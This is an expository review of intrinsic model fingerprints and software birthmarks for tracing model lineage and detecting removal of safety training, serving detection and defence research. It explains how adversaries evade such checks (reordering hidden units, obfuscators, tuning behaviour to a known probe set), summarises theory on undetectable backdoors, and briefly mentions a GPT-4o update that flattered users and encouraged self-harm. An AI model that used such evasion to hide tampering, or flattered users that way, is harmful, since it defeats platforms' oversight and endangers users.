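# Can intrinsic model fingerprints survive an adversary who knows they are being measured?

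## What an intrinsic fingerprint is and what it is asked to prove

An intrinsic fingerprint is a measurement used to identify a neural network from properties it already has, rather than from a marker planted in it. The method was developed for copying disputes, in which a developer finds a model suspiciously like its own and wants evidence that somebody took the original and altered it. Researchers have since tried similar measurements to detect whether somebody has removed a published model's safety training. In both cases, the person who altered the model may be an *informed adversary*, someone who knows how the measurement works and plans around it.

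The models discussed here are mostly large language models, the kind behind chatbots. Such a model consists of *weights*, billions of numbers set during training, and an *architecture*, the fixed scheme for combining those numbers with an input. Text passes through a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones. These intermediate numbers are the model's *activations*, or hidden representations. A *checkpoint* is a saved file of weights. In an *open-weight release*, the developer publishes the checkpoint, and anyone can then download, run, change and share it.

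People change checkpoints all the time, mostly for routine reasons. Fine-tuning continues training on new data. Merging combines the weights of several models into one. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, and pruning deletes weights or whole parts of the network to make it smaller. Each of these produces a different file, but the resulting model still descends from the original.

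The simplest way to identify a model is by its file's cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the file's contents. Two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical, and changing a single bit gives a completely different hash. A publisher's signed hash can therefore establish that a download is byte for byte what the publisher released. It cannot show that one model was derived from another, because a quantized copy fails to match just as an unrelated model does.

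Watermarks tolerate change better, but they need preparation. The owner embeds a signal before release, either in the weights or in the way the model responds to a secret trigger, and looks for it afterwards. (Text watermarks are different. They mark a model's output so that people can trace the text.) *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) recounts that "model fingerprinting" once meant only methods that plant nothing, but researchers later used the term for planted triggers too. The survey accepts the broader usage and divides fingerprints into invasive and intrinsic. An invasive, or *embedded*, fingerprint is the same thing as a model watermark. For an intrinsic fingerprint, the examiner uses the model as it stands: its weights, its activations, its answers to a fixed set of questions, or its reactions to specially built inputs. This doesn't reduce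 the model's performance, and it works on models that developers released years ago without planning for tracing.

### The software birthmark

Programmers had to prove copying before model developers did. IBM once proved in court that the startup code in its PC-AT computer's ROM had been copied. Its evidence was the order in which the code pushed and popped registers, that is, saved and restored the processor's small internal stores. The order is largely arbitrary, so an independent author would have had little reason to choose the same one. *Detecting Software Theft via Whole Program Path Birthmarks* (Myles and Collberg, 2004) gives the case as an early use of a *software birthmark*, a characteristic that a program already has and that can identify it. The paper traces the word to Derrick Grover, who used "birthmark" for characteristics that occur by chance and "fingerprint" for those put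 there on purpose, roughly the reverse of how researchers on intrinsic fingerprints use the terms now.

The standard definition comes from Haruaki Tamada and colleagues, and Myles and Collberg restate it. Take two programs, p and q, and a procedure f that reads certain characteristics off a program. The result f(p) counts as a birthmark of p if and only if

1. f(p) comes from p alone, without any extra information, and
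2. if q is a copy of p, then f(p) = f(q).

"Copy" here includes a program in which a thief has renamed every identifier, provided that it still behaves as the original does. Identical behaviour is not enough to make one program a copy of another. If one programmer computes factorials with a loop and another uses recursion, their programs will agree on every input, but neither is a copy of the other.

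The second condition requires a copy to match the original, but it doesn't require unrelated programs to differ. An f that returned 7 for every program would satisfy it. A match is therefore not evidence of copying until someone has shown that f also distinguishes unrelated programs, so the definition comes with two further properties.

*Credibility* means that f(p) ≠ f(q) when different people independently wrote programs p and q to do the same task. *Resilience* to a class of transformations T means that f(p) = f(p′) when applying T to p produces p′. Every transformation in T is *function-preserving*, meaning that it rewrites the code without changing the outputs. (Myles and Collberg called this property "resistance to transformation" in 2004 and "resilience" in *k-gram Based Software Birthmarks* (2005).) Credibility and resilience tend to conflict.

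A birthmark is resilient only to the transformations in T, such as renaming or the changes made by one particular obfuscator, a tool that scrambles code without changing what the code does. The definition does not guarantee resilience to any transformation outside T. This matters because the people who use these tools are not always friendly. The 2005 paper already places the value of birthmarks in detecting theft by "a potentially hostile adversary".

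In 2004, Myles and Collberg added a second kind of birthmark, f(p, i), which the examiner obtains by running p on a chosen input i. They call it dynamic, to distinguish it from the static kind, which comes from reading the code. The distinction applies quite well to language models. A fingerprint taken from the weights is static, while one taken from the activations is dynamic, with i replaced by a *probe set*, a fixed collection of inputs that the examiner may keep secret.

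Even a perfect birthmark is only evidence that one program is a copy of the other. It does not establish who wrote the original or who is guilty of piracy. It also cannot show which program came first, because f(p) = f(q) is symmetric in p and q.

Work on models uses other names for the two properties. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask for *uniqueness*, meaning that unrelated models should get a low similarity score even if they share an architecture, and *robustness*, meaning that a derived model should keep a high score after someone has transformed it. (Xu and colleagues call uniqueness "reliability".) These properties correspond to credibility and resilience, except that classical resilience covers only changes that preserve function, whereas fine-tuning is meant to alter what a model does. A claim of robustness to fine-tuning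 is therefore broader than anything in the 2004 definition, and vaguer, because there is no natural limit to how far fine-tuning can go. Software researchers have since moved in the same direction. In *Project-wise Comparison of Software Birthmarks Using Weighted Partial Similarity*, Fedorov, Monden, Tamada and colleagues (2026) count a program as derived even when someone has rewritten parts of it and added new functions, reasoning that people who reuse code usually do this.

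### Scores, thresholds and errors

Exact equality is too strict a test once a copy has changed, so in practice the examiner compares the two fingerprints with a similarity function, which typically returns a number between 0 and 1, and checks the result against a chosen threshold. Following earlier work, Tang and colleagues count two models as related if they score 0.5 or more.

Suppose a method gives four pairs of related models scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.45, and four pairs of unrelated models scores of 0.60, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. A threshold of 0.5 identifies three of the four related pairs, a *true positive rate* of 75%, but also wrongly links one of the four unrelated pairs, a *false positive rate* of 25%. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 identifies the fourth related pair but keeps the false match. Raising it to 0.65 removes the false match but still misses the related pair at 0.45.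 No threshold classifies all eight pairs correctly, because one related pair scores lower than one unrelated pair.

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a method's performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. In the example, the related pair scores higher in 15 of the 16 comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.94. A perfect method gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. The AUROC is useful for comparing methods, but a verdict on an actual model depends on where the threshold is set, which the AUROC doesn't determine.

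Tang and colleagues found such an overlap when they tested an existing method that compares activations. It gave the base version of a small Qwen3 model a score of 0.674 against its own instruction-tuned version and 0.685 against a Qwen2.5 model. Both Qwen lines come from Alibaba, but neither base model derives from the other.

### Lineage and integrity

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists two questions that research on where models come from has to answer: "What model is this?" and "What modifications has it undergone since its original release?" The first is the *lineage question* of whether one model descends from another. The second becomes the *integrity question* when it is limited to changes that matter, which here means the loss of safety training.

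Birthmarks were built to answer the lineage question, which comes up in practice. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large model to Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing models. Xu and colleagues report that the chief executive of the French developer Mistral later confirmed it was an internal Mistral model, which an employee of a business partner had made public. The same year, the makers of Llama3-V withdrew it after outsiders noticed that it derived from somebody else's model without credit.

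Suppose the developer of a well-known open-weight model has trained it to decline harmful requests. Somebody then alters the weights so that it no longer declines them, and uploads the result under a new name. This is an example of *safety removal*, which is any change to a model's weights that removes its trained tendency to refuse. A good lineage fingerprint will correctly identify the upload as a descendant of the well-known model, but it would give the same result for a harmless quantized copy.

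Xu and Sheng (2026) report results for a case like this in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*. Their fingerprint records how a model's activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts, which should make it especially sensitive to safety removal. Two variants with broken safety training scored about 0.5 against their own family, while ordinary fine-tunes and merges mostly scored between 0.67 and 0.93. Unrelated models scored below 0.1, so both variants still count as family under the threshold of 0.2 that Xu and Sheng suggest.

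Xu and Sheng's other results cast doubt on their proposal that the drop to 0.5 could itself serve as a forensic sign of tampering. In the Llama 3.1 family, a pruned model scored only about 0.3 against its siblings, and a distilled one (a model that learned from another model's outputs) scored between 0.53 and 0.63 against its unpruned siblings. Neither pruning nor distillation is intended to change refusals. A score of 0.5 means that the model changed substantially, but it doesn't identify the kind of change.

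Lineage and integrity should also be kept separate for a more general reason. A resilient fingerprint changes little when the model does, and safety removal is a change to the model, so the better a fingerprint is at establishing lineage, the less it can be expected to detect a loss of integrity. The adversaries also have different goals. A thief who denies copying wants to lower the similarity score, while someone hiding safety removal wants the altered model to pass for the intact one and will often gladly admit the lineage, since a famous parent attracts downloads. An integrity check therefore needs a *reference model*, a trusted original to compare with the suspect, and a measurement that reacts to the loss of refusals and to as little else as possible.

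### Why a hosting platform would want to know

A company that runs its model on its own servers can add filters and watch for misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that anyone with the weights of an open-weight model can trivially disable or bypass the filters that ship with it. Most of the remaining safeguards are trained into the weights, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that these, too, are much easier to remove when the weights are public. The stakes rise as models become more capable, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones.

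Developers also cannot take back an open-weight model once they have released it. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI reverted an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI has no comparable way to recall gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

Platforms can at least decide what they host and how they label it, but Casper and colleagues report that platforms struggle to find the models that break their rules. Names and descriptions help when the uploader is candid. But 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original safety-removed models on Hugging Face and found that other users repackage each one 2.4 times on average. Taking down the original therefore leaves copies in other formats under other accounts. A measurement that survived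 quantization could in principle find those copies whatever their uploaders called them.

A platform could also send harmful requests to each model and read the answers. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, used an automated version of this test to decide which test models had really lost their refusals. But the test covers only the requests that somebody thought to try, and Hurtado wanted a way to check the checkpoint itself before anyone deploys it. The resulting score had an AUROC of 0.95 on 57 models with their refusals removed and 37 with harmless edits. At the chosen threshold, it caught 53 of the 57 (a true positive rate of 0.93) and wrongly flagged about 5 of the 37 (a false positive rate of 0.14).

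Those rates are good for a first filter, but their usefulness depends on how rare the target is. If a platform received 1,000 modified models, 20 of which had lost their safety training, a check with Hurtado's rates would catch about 19 of the 20 and also flag about 137 harmless models. Roughly seven of every eight flags would be false, even if no adversary tried to evade the check. Hurtado therefore treats a flag as a reason for review, not rejection.

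## What theory guarantees and what it rules out

A better measurement might lower error rates like Hurtado's, but no measurement can be perfectly credible and also resilient to every function-preserving change. The proof takes four steps:

1. Two people independently write programs p and q, which compute exactly the same function.
2. Credibility therefore requires f(p) ≠ f(q).
3. Replacing p by q leaves every output the same, so the replacement is a function-preserving change.
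4. Resilience to every function-preserving change therefore requires f(p) = f(q).

Steps 2 and 4 contradict each other. The proof holds for any f, even if the examiner has unlimited computing power. Its only factual premise is that such a pair of programs exists, and the two factorial programs, one with a loop and one with recursion, are an example.

Whether a change preserves function depends only on inputs and outputs, so replacing p entirely with q qualifies, though one might object that this doesn't transform p at all. To exclude such replacement, one has to limit which edits count, consider the resources they require, or ask how q was produced. Researchers have tried all three approaches.

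*Birthmarks*, a page on Haruaki Tamada's website, describes the ideal birthmark as resilient to any equivalent transformation and credible even for programs with the same specification. The page calls satisfying both properties completely difficult. That may be right for programs that only share a specification, since their outputs can still differ wherever the specification leaves room, but satisfying both is impossible for programs that agree on every input.

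The strict proof does not apply to language models, because two developers who train separately will not produce models that give the same output for every input. A complete record of a model's outputs would therefore distinguish it from independent models and would survive every function-preserving change, but not the first fine-tune, which changes the outputs. Once a fingerprint has to tolerate changes in behaviour, the contradiction returns as a trade-off, because the more a copy may drift and still count as a copy, the more likely an independent model is to fall within the same range.

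Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, put this trade-off into a formula. Their method applies to classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes. The owner takes an input that the model classifies confidently, finds the smallest nudge δ that changes the model's answer, and stretches that nudge by a factor τ. A suspect model that gives the same changed answer on the stretched input is probably a copy. If τ is too small, the input lies so close to the boundary between classes that a slight modification of the copy flips the answer back. If τ is too large, independent models may change their answers as well. Yang and colleagues derive the condition

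1 + 2ε / (c‖δ‖) < τ < m / (2L‖δ‖)

Here ‖δ‖ is the length of the nudge, ε is the most that modifying a copy can shift its raw class scores, and c is how steeply the difference between the original model's class scores changes at the boundary. For independent models, m is the smallest margin by which the correct class outscores the others on the original input, and L limits how fast the models' scores can change as the input changes.

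Suppose, with invented numbers, that ‖δ‖ = 1, c = 4, m = 8 and L = 2. The upper limit is then 2. If modification shifts the scores by at most ε = 1, the lower limit is 1.5, and any τ between 1.5 and 2 works. If a more determined copier can shift them by ε = 3, the lower limit rises to 2.5, above the upper limit, so no τ works.

Even when the interval isn't empty, the guarantee is in practice only as good as the models used to estimate ε, m and L. These values are supposed to cover every possible copy and independent model, but nobody can examine all of those, so Yang and colleagues estimate the values from finite pools of stand-in models. They also relax the worst-case estimates, which could otherwise leave no valid τ.

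### Limiting the changes or counting their cost

The standard definition already avoids this contradiction by requiring resilience only to a listed class of changes T, provided that no change in T turns one of two independent programs into the other. But an informed adversary has good reason to choose a change outside T.

A wider T makes the guarantee more useful but less exact. Fedorov and colleagues count partly rewritten programs as copies, and they test resilience by comparing different versions of the same project. Their T is therefore whatever the developers changed between releases. This is reasonable to measure, but those developers weren't trying to hide anything.

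A fingerprint can be useful even if evasion is possible, as long as evading it takes more effort than the theft is worth. Replacing a program p with an independently written program q defeats any credible birthmark, but a thief who writes q has gained little by stealing p. The equivalent for a language model is training a new one from scratch.

Software protection as a whole rests on this reasoning. De Sutter (2025), in *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria*, considers attackers who control the machine running the program. These attackers always succeed given enough time and resources, so the defender aims to make their return on investment negative.

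Measuring how much work evasion takes is harder. De Sutter draws on Collberg, Thomborson and Low, who in 1997 defined resilience for obfuscation, not for birthmarks. They called an obfuscation resilient if an automatic tool has trouble undoing it, and they counted the time a programmer needs to build the tool as well as the running time and memory it uses. De Sutter objects that once somebody publishes such a tool, everyone can reuse it. The same objection applies to fingerprints, because their resilience depends on the easiest evasion that works, and a single code release can reduce the work it takes to almost nothing.

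*Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (De Sutter, Schrittwieser et al., 2024) reviewed 571 papers on software protection and found only 7 that both introduced a technique and evaluated the countermeasures an adversary might adopt.

### Copying as a fact of history

The remaining repair is to define copying as an event in which somebody took p and made q from it. This fits the ordinary meaning of the word and excludes the independent author by definition. But the history of a text can't be fully recovered from the text itself. Two programmers who have never met can write the same one-line function, character for character, and any f that takes only the text as input must return the same result for both. Such a coincidence is less likely in a longer text, so the examiner can use its improbability as evidence of copying, as IBM did with its register instructions.

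For neural networks, the examiner can calculate the improbability. Training starts from a random *initialization*, which gives every weight a random value. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) defines two models as independent if they started from independent random initializations. The definition concerns only the models' origins, so a fine-tune is not independent of its parent, but a model trained from a new random initialization on another model's outputs counts as independent, however closely it imitates the other.

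Their test relies on the fact that the order of a layer's *hidden units* is arbitrary. A hidden unit computes one of the intermediate numbers in a layer, and it has its own incoming and outgoing weights. If someone puts the units in a different order and moves their weights with them, the network computes exactly what it did before. To test whether model B is independent of model A, the examiner proceeds as follows:

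1. Measure the similarity between A and B, for example by comparing their weights position by position.
2. Make many copies of A, each with its hidden units in a new random order, and measure the similarity between each copy and B.
3. See where the real A ranks among the shuffled copies.

If B was trained from an independent initialization, the order of A's units is unrelated to B, so the real A is equally likely to take any rank among its shuffled copies. With 99 copies, it ranks first with probability 1/100. If B is an ordinary fine-tune of A, its units are still in A's order, so the real A should score higher than all the copies.

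Zhu and colleagues prove that the resulting *p-value* is exact. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models are independent. The proof assumes that A's initialization and training treated all hidden units alike, but nothing about how B was produced. The examiner can therefore fix the false positive rate in advance, even without trusting the supplier of B.

The test has no matching guarantee of resilience. If someone fine-tunes A and then shuffles the hidden units, A's order no longer corresponds to B's, and the test will probably miss the copy. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that pairs up the two models' hidden units before comparing them. This second test withstands shuffling but doesn't give exact p-values. Only experiments support the claim that it rarely flags independent models as copies. On 141 independent pairs, its results behaved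 roughly like p-values.

### What the theory of obfuscation adds

In principle, someone who copies a program could remove every trace of the original author's choices. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues) describes a way to do this for circuits, which are programs written as fixed networks of logic gates. The procedure replaces a circuit with the alphabetically first circuit of the same size that computes the same function, so all equivalent circuits of that size produce the same result. The procedure is well defined, but the obvious way to carry it out is to search an astronomically long list of circuits.

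Barak and colleagues also define an efficient relative of this procedure, the *indistinguishability obfuscator*. It rewrites circuits so that no efficient test can distinguish the results for two equivalent circuits of the same size. Suppose a thief obfuscates a stolen p this way, and an honest author obfuscates an independent but equivalent q of the same size. Any efficient birthmark must then flag both results about equally often. This repeats the opening contradiction, but the thief now needs only one efficient transformation. Barak and colleagues also prove that if efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist, they can remove any watermark that leaves the program's function exactly unchanged.

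Cryptographers believe, based on well-founded assumptions, that these obfuscators exist, but Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) say in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that constructions using them are far from practical. For now, that impracticality protects birthmarks from this kind of erasure.

Barak and colleagues are better known for a theorem that sounds like the opposite. First presented in 2001, it rules out one kind of general-purpose obfuscation, which would turn any program into a "virtual black box", so that a person holding the code could learn nothing more from it than by running it. The proof constructs programs whose original source code can be recovered by anyone with an efficient program that computes the same function, while someone who can only submit inputs and read outputs learns practically nothing about it.

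The theorem doesn't imply that some trace of a program's origin always survives obfuscation. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and the theorem leaves open how well ordinary programs can be disguised. An obfuscator that fails to hide everything may still hide the one characteristic that a birthmark measures. Even for the contrived programs, recovering the source would not be evidence of copying, because the same source can be recovered from an equivalent, independently written program.

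### Invariance to a named change

Designers can still guarantee *invariance*, which means proving that a fingerprint stays exactly the same under a named class of changes. Reordering hidden units is the most important case, since it requires no retraining and leaves the model's abilities untouched. A very small network shows how it works:

y = 2·relu(x1) + 3·relu(x2)

The function relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The network has two hidden units, one for each term. The unit for x1 has incoming weights (1, 0) and outgoing weight 2. The unit for x2 has incoming weights (0, 1) and outgoing weight 3.

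Swapping the two units, along with all their weights, gives y = 3·relu(x2) + 2·relu(x1), which is the same function. But the first-layer weights, written out in a row, change from (1, 0, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 1, 0). *Cosine similarity*, a common way to compare such lists, multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the lists' Euclidean lengths. It is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles. Here every entry-by-entry product is 0, so the similarity to the original weights falls from 1 to 0 although the function is unchanged.

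The *singular values* of a weight matrix measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs along certain perpendicular directions. For this network, both singular values are 1 before and after the swap.

This holds for any reordering. To reorder the units is to multiply by a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and each column and 0 everywhere else. Such a matrix is orthogonal, meaning that PᵀP = I, the identity matrix. Two consequences follow:

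- **Norms.** The norm, or length, of a list of activations h is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Since ‖Ph‖² = hᵀPᵀPh = hᵀh = ‖h‖², reordering cannot change it. In plain terms, a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.
- **Singular values.** The singular values of a matrix W are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW. After reordering, W becomes PW, and (PW)ᵀ(PW) = WᵀPᵀPW = WᵀW, so they stay the same too.

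Tang and colleagues use the argument about norms to prove that permutation does not affect their trajectory fingerprint, TrFP. Zhu and colleagues instead undo the permutation before comparing in their second test.

A fingerprint's guarantee covers only the changes its designers had in mind. One fingerprint's designers showed that it withstood simple output-preserving transformations of the weights, but Zhu and colleagues later found other transformations that evaded it.

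### When the adversary wants a match

A copier wants the similarity to fall, while someone hiding that they removed a model's safeguards wants it to stay high. The same small network can show how these opposite goals change which fingerprints are useful.

If someone changes the sign of one incoming weight, the network computes a different function, y = 2·relu(x1) + 3·relu(−x2). When both inputs are 1, the output drops from 5 to 2. In this example, the sign change represents a harmful edit and the swap represents a harmless one.

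| Network | Output when x1 = x2 = 1 | Cosine similarity to the original | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Hidden units swapped | 5 | 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Sign of one weight changed | 2 | 0 | 1 and 1 |

Singular values work better than cosine similarity for the lineage question, because they correctly match both altered networks to their parent. Neither measurement helps with the integrity question, because the harmful edit leaves the singular values unchanged and affects the cosine similarity exactly as the harmless swap does.

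A fingerprint that no edit could change might be ideal for tracing a model's lineage, but it would be useless for checking its integrity. An integrity fingerprint should react to safety removal and ignore routine changes. That is demanding but not contradictory, unlike combining perfect credibility with unlimited resilience, because safety removal does not preserve function and so changes the model's behaviour. The difficulty is finding inputs that reveal the change. In the small network, the original and the version with the changed sign agree whenever x2 = 0, so an examiner who probed only such inputs would see no difference. An adversary who knows the probe set can try to preserve the model's behaviour on those inputs alone, which is a good reason to keep the set secret.

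The reversal also limits what published robustness tests can show. Tang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows their algorithm but not their probe set, and who may optimize the altered model to *lower* its similarity to the original. If the similarity score stays high anyway, the fingerprint is good evidence of lineage. But someone hiding safety removal wants a high score, so the same result is no evidence that the fingerprint would expose them. Work on false ownership claims, which Tang and colleagues also mention, is closer to the integrity problem because the adversary there also wants a match.

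Theory rules out efficient detection of some kinds of tampering. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can tamper with a model so that no efficient test detects it. This holds for any model if the tester can only query it, but only for certain networks with one hidden layer if the tester can also see the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues later extended undetectable tampering to a restricted class of deeper networks. However, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned training data cannot hide a trigger with cryptographic strength. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser and Shafer, 2024) shows that, under certain conditions, a defender can remove tampering without being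 able to detect it.

Ordinary safety removal is still detectable, because a model that has lost its refusals will answer a harmful request. The 2022 theorem concerns tampering that a tester cannot find by querying the model, so it would be more relevant to a model that dropped its refusals only on receiving a secret signal. When the weights are visible, the theorem concerns telling a tampered model from honestly trained models in general, not from a particular reference model. An examiner who has the reference model can always establish that the two files differ, but this does not show whether the difference matters.

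## Experiments on program birthmarks and standard obfuscators

Credibility and resilience conflict in theory, but only experiments can show how large the trade-off is for a working birthmark. Researchers began measuring this in about 2004, mostly on Java programs. Java developers usually distribute *bytecode*, simple instructions for a virtual machine. Bytecode is fairly easy to turn back into readable source code, so Java programs were easy to steal, and a thief could disguise one by running it through an off-the-shelf obfuscator. The researchers ran programs through the same kind of obfuscator and measured how much of the birthmark remained.

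### Sequences of instructions

The birthmark that Myles and Collberg proposed in 2005 uses *opcodes*, the part of each instruction that names the operation, such as adding two numbers or jumping to another instruction. A *k-gram* is a run of k consecutive opcodes. The examiner slides a window of length k along each method (a named procedure) and collects the distinct k-grams from the whole program p into one set, the birthmark f(p). The set contains no names, so renaming everything in the program has no effect. It also leaves out how often and in what order the k-grams occur, so a thief gains little by rearranging methods or duplicating blocks of code.

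The similarity score is the share of the original's k-grams that also occur in the suspect program:

s(p, q) = |f(p) ∩ f(q)| / |f(p)|

Myles and Collberg chose this measure, known as *containment*, because a thief may copy one module into a larger product. Unlike a symmetric measure, which divides by the number of distinct k-grams in the two programs together, containment doesn't fall as the thief adds code. But a very large suspect program contains many common sequences anyway, so a small original can score high against it by chance. If nobody knows which program came first, the examiner computes the score in both directions and takes the higher one.

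Suppose the original consists of the opcodes A B C D E F, and a thief inserts one harmless instruction to get A B C X D E F. For k = 2, the original has five k-grams (AB, BC, CD, DE and EF). Only CD is missing from the copy, so the score is 4/5. For k = 4, the original has three k-grams (ABCD, BCDE and CDEF). The insertion breaks all three, so the score is 0/3. The table adds an independently written program that has the same six opcodes in the order F A B D C E.

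| k | Score of the altered copy | Score of the independent program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6/6 | 6/6 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 2/4 | 0/4 |
| 4 | 0/3 | 0/3 |

At k = 1, the copy and the independently written program both match the original completely, so the birthmark has perfect resilience but no credibility. At k = 4, neither program matches at all. Only k = 2 and k = 3 distinguish the copy from the independently written program.

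Real programs are longer, so each insertion breaks a smaller fraction of their k-grams. One insertion breaks at most k − 1 of the original's k-grams, the ones that span the insertion point. A method of 1,000 instructions has 996 5-grams, and a single insertion breaks at most 4 of them.

### Testing the k-gram birthmark

To measure credibility, Myles and Collberg collected 222 Java programs from the internet, the smallest with 2 methods and the largest with 11,329. Longer sequences were much more distinctive. The collection contained only 197 different opcodes, each of which occurred about 27,000 times on average. It contained 310,659 different 4-grams, which occurred about 16 times each, and more than a million different 7-grams, which occurred about 4 times each. (Myles and Collberg write that the ratio of distinct to total k-grams falls as k grows. Their figures show it rising, which is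 what their argument needs.)

They then sorted the programs into 111 pairs and scored each pair with k from 1 to 8. The scores fell as k grew, but at k = 8 five pairs still scored above 60%, one of them 100%. Inspection showed that the pair at 100% was the same program twice, and the other four each paired two versions of one program. The birthmark had thus detected five real relationships that the experimenters hadn't planned for. The other 106 pairs scored below 55% at k = 4 and no higher than 40% at k = 5.

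This is a good result, but 106 pairs aren't many. Even with no false matches among them, the actual false positive rate could be nearly 3%, at the 95% confidence level. Most of the pairs were probably also easy to tell apart, because two programs taken at random from the internet usually do different jobs. Myles and Collberg tested the harder case of independent programs that do the same job on only two tiny problems, computing factorials and generating Fibonacci numbers, each solved once with a loop and once with recursion. The two solutions to each problem were 30% similar at k = 2 and less similar at higher values of k.

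The resilience test used a single Java program, Conzilla, which has 524 classes (units that group data with the methods that work on them) and 3,092 methods. Myles and Collberg ran Conzilla through two obfuscators, Codeshield and Smokescreen, at their strongest settings, and through SandMark, a research tool with 33 transformations. After Codeshield, the similarity was 100% for every k from 2 to 8. After Smokescreen, it fell from 93% to 62% as k increased. Of the 33 SandMark transformations, 25 left a similarity of at least 80%.

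Myles and Collberg recommend k = 4 or 5. At those values, only 11 transformations reduced similarity to 90% or less. Going beyond 5 would have gained little, since the upper limit for the 106 unrelated pairs stayed at 40% while altered copies of Conzilla continued to lose similarity. But they chose k using the same pairs and transformations that they then offered as evidence for the method, so a fresh set of programs might well have given worse results.

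### The Tamada birthmarks on the same program

The main alternative at the time was a set of four birthmarks from Tamada, Nakamura and colleagues, in *Design and Evaluation of Birthmarks for Detecting Theft of Java Programs*. For each class, the examiner records the starting values of its variables, the sequence of calls it makes to well-known libraries, the chain of library classes it inherits from, and an alphabetical list of the library classes it uses. Tamada and colleagues tested the set on 376 classes from Ant, a software build tool. Similarity between each class and its transformed version averaged 93% across three obfuscators and an optimizer. Similarity between different classes in the same package averaged between 8% and 14% in the four packages they examined.

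Myles and Collberg got very different results when they applied the same birthmarks to all of Conzilla. Each SandMark row in the table below covers several transformations applied in succession.

| Change to Conzilla | Four Tamada birthmarks combined | 5-grams |
|---|---|---|
| First SandMark combination | 49% | 84% |
| Second SandMark combination | 1% | 65% |
| Codeshield | 5% | 100% |
| Smokescreen | 7% | 74% |

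How bad these scores are depends on the threshold. *A Dynamic Birthmark for Java* (Schuler, Dallmeier and Lindig, 2007) gives a rule based on a cutoff from Myles's 2006 doctoral thesis. A score of at least 80% means one program is a copy of the other, 20% or less means they are independent, and anything in between is inconclusive. Under this rule, the 5-grams correctly identify two of the four altered Conzillas as copies and leave two undecided. The combined Tamada birthmarks leave one undecided and misclassify the other three as independent.

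The two research groups' figures for Codeshield are especially far apart, at 89% on Ant and 5% on Conzilla. Part of the gap may come from the programs themselves, but the procedures also differed. Tamada and colleagues knew which transformed class belonged to which original. Myles and Collberg compared the two programs as wholes, without matching up their classes, and three of the four birthmarks depend on the order of their entries. The problem resembles comparing two models' weights position by position after the hidden units of one have been shuffled. Matching the classes first might recover much of the similarity, but an examiner with a renamed and rearranged program doesn't know which class is which, and comparing every class with every other may take too long for a large program.

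The inheritance birthmark, by contrast, scored 100% after each of three commercial obfuscators in an earlier experiment, but Myles and Collberg considered it too weak to use alone because it could easily match unrelated programs. In *Java Birthmarks*, Tamada, Nakamura and colleagues (2005) found that it sometimes failed to separate completely different classes, most of which inherited directly from `Object`, the root of Java's class hierarchy, and so had nearly the same birthmark.

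Combining birthmarks doesn't necessarily help either. When Myles and Collberg added the 5-grams to the Tamada set, the four scores rose to 75%, 21%, 75% and 55%. As they point out, this is stronger evidence of theft than the Tamada set provides, but all four scores were higher with the 5-grams alone.

In their 2005 paper, Tamada and colleagues also compiled the source code of one package with three different compilers and compared the birthmarks. The similarity averaged 90%, slightly below the 93% they had measured on Ant after obfuscation and optimization. The comparison is rough because the packages were different, but switching compilers could reduce similarity about as much as using an obfuscator. A reduced score is therefore poor evidence that anyone tried to hide something.

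### The path of a whole run

An obfuscator rewrites a program's text, but the program still has to do the same work when it runs. Myles and Collberg used this in 2004 to design the first dynamic birthmark, which they based on the path that a program takes through its own code. The examiner builds this *whole-program-path birthmark* in five steps:

1. Divide the program into blocks of instructions that always run together, and label every possible route from one block to the next.
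2. Run the program on a chosen input and record the labels in the order in which the program follows those routes.
3. Compress the record by replacing repeated stretches with rules.
4. Draw the rules as a graph, with an arrow from each rule to everything it contains.
5. Delete the original labels, leaving only the rules and the arrows between them.

If a loop runs four times, taking one branch on the first two passes and another on the last two, the record might be 1 2347 2347 2567 2567 8. Compression replaces 2347 with a rule R1 and 2567 with a rule R2, so the run becomes 1 R1 R1 R2 R2 8. After the last step, the graph has one point for the whole run, with two arrows to R1 and two to R2. It shows that the run contains two patterns that each occur twice, but not what the program does in either.

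To compare two programs, the examiner finds the largest piece their graphs share and divides its size by the size of the original's graph. This score again measures containment, so adding code to the suspect program doesn't lower it.

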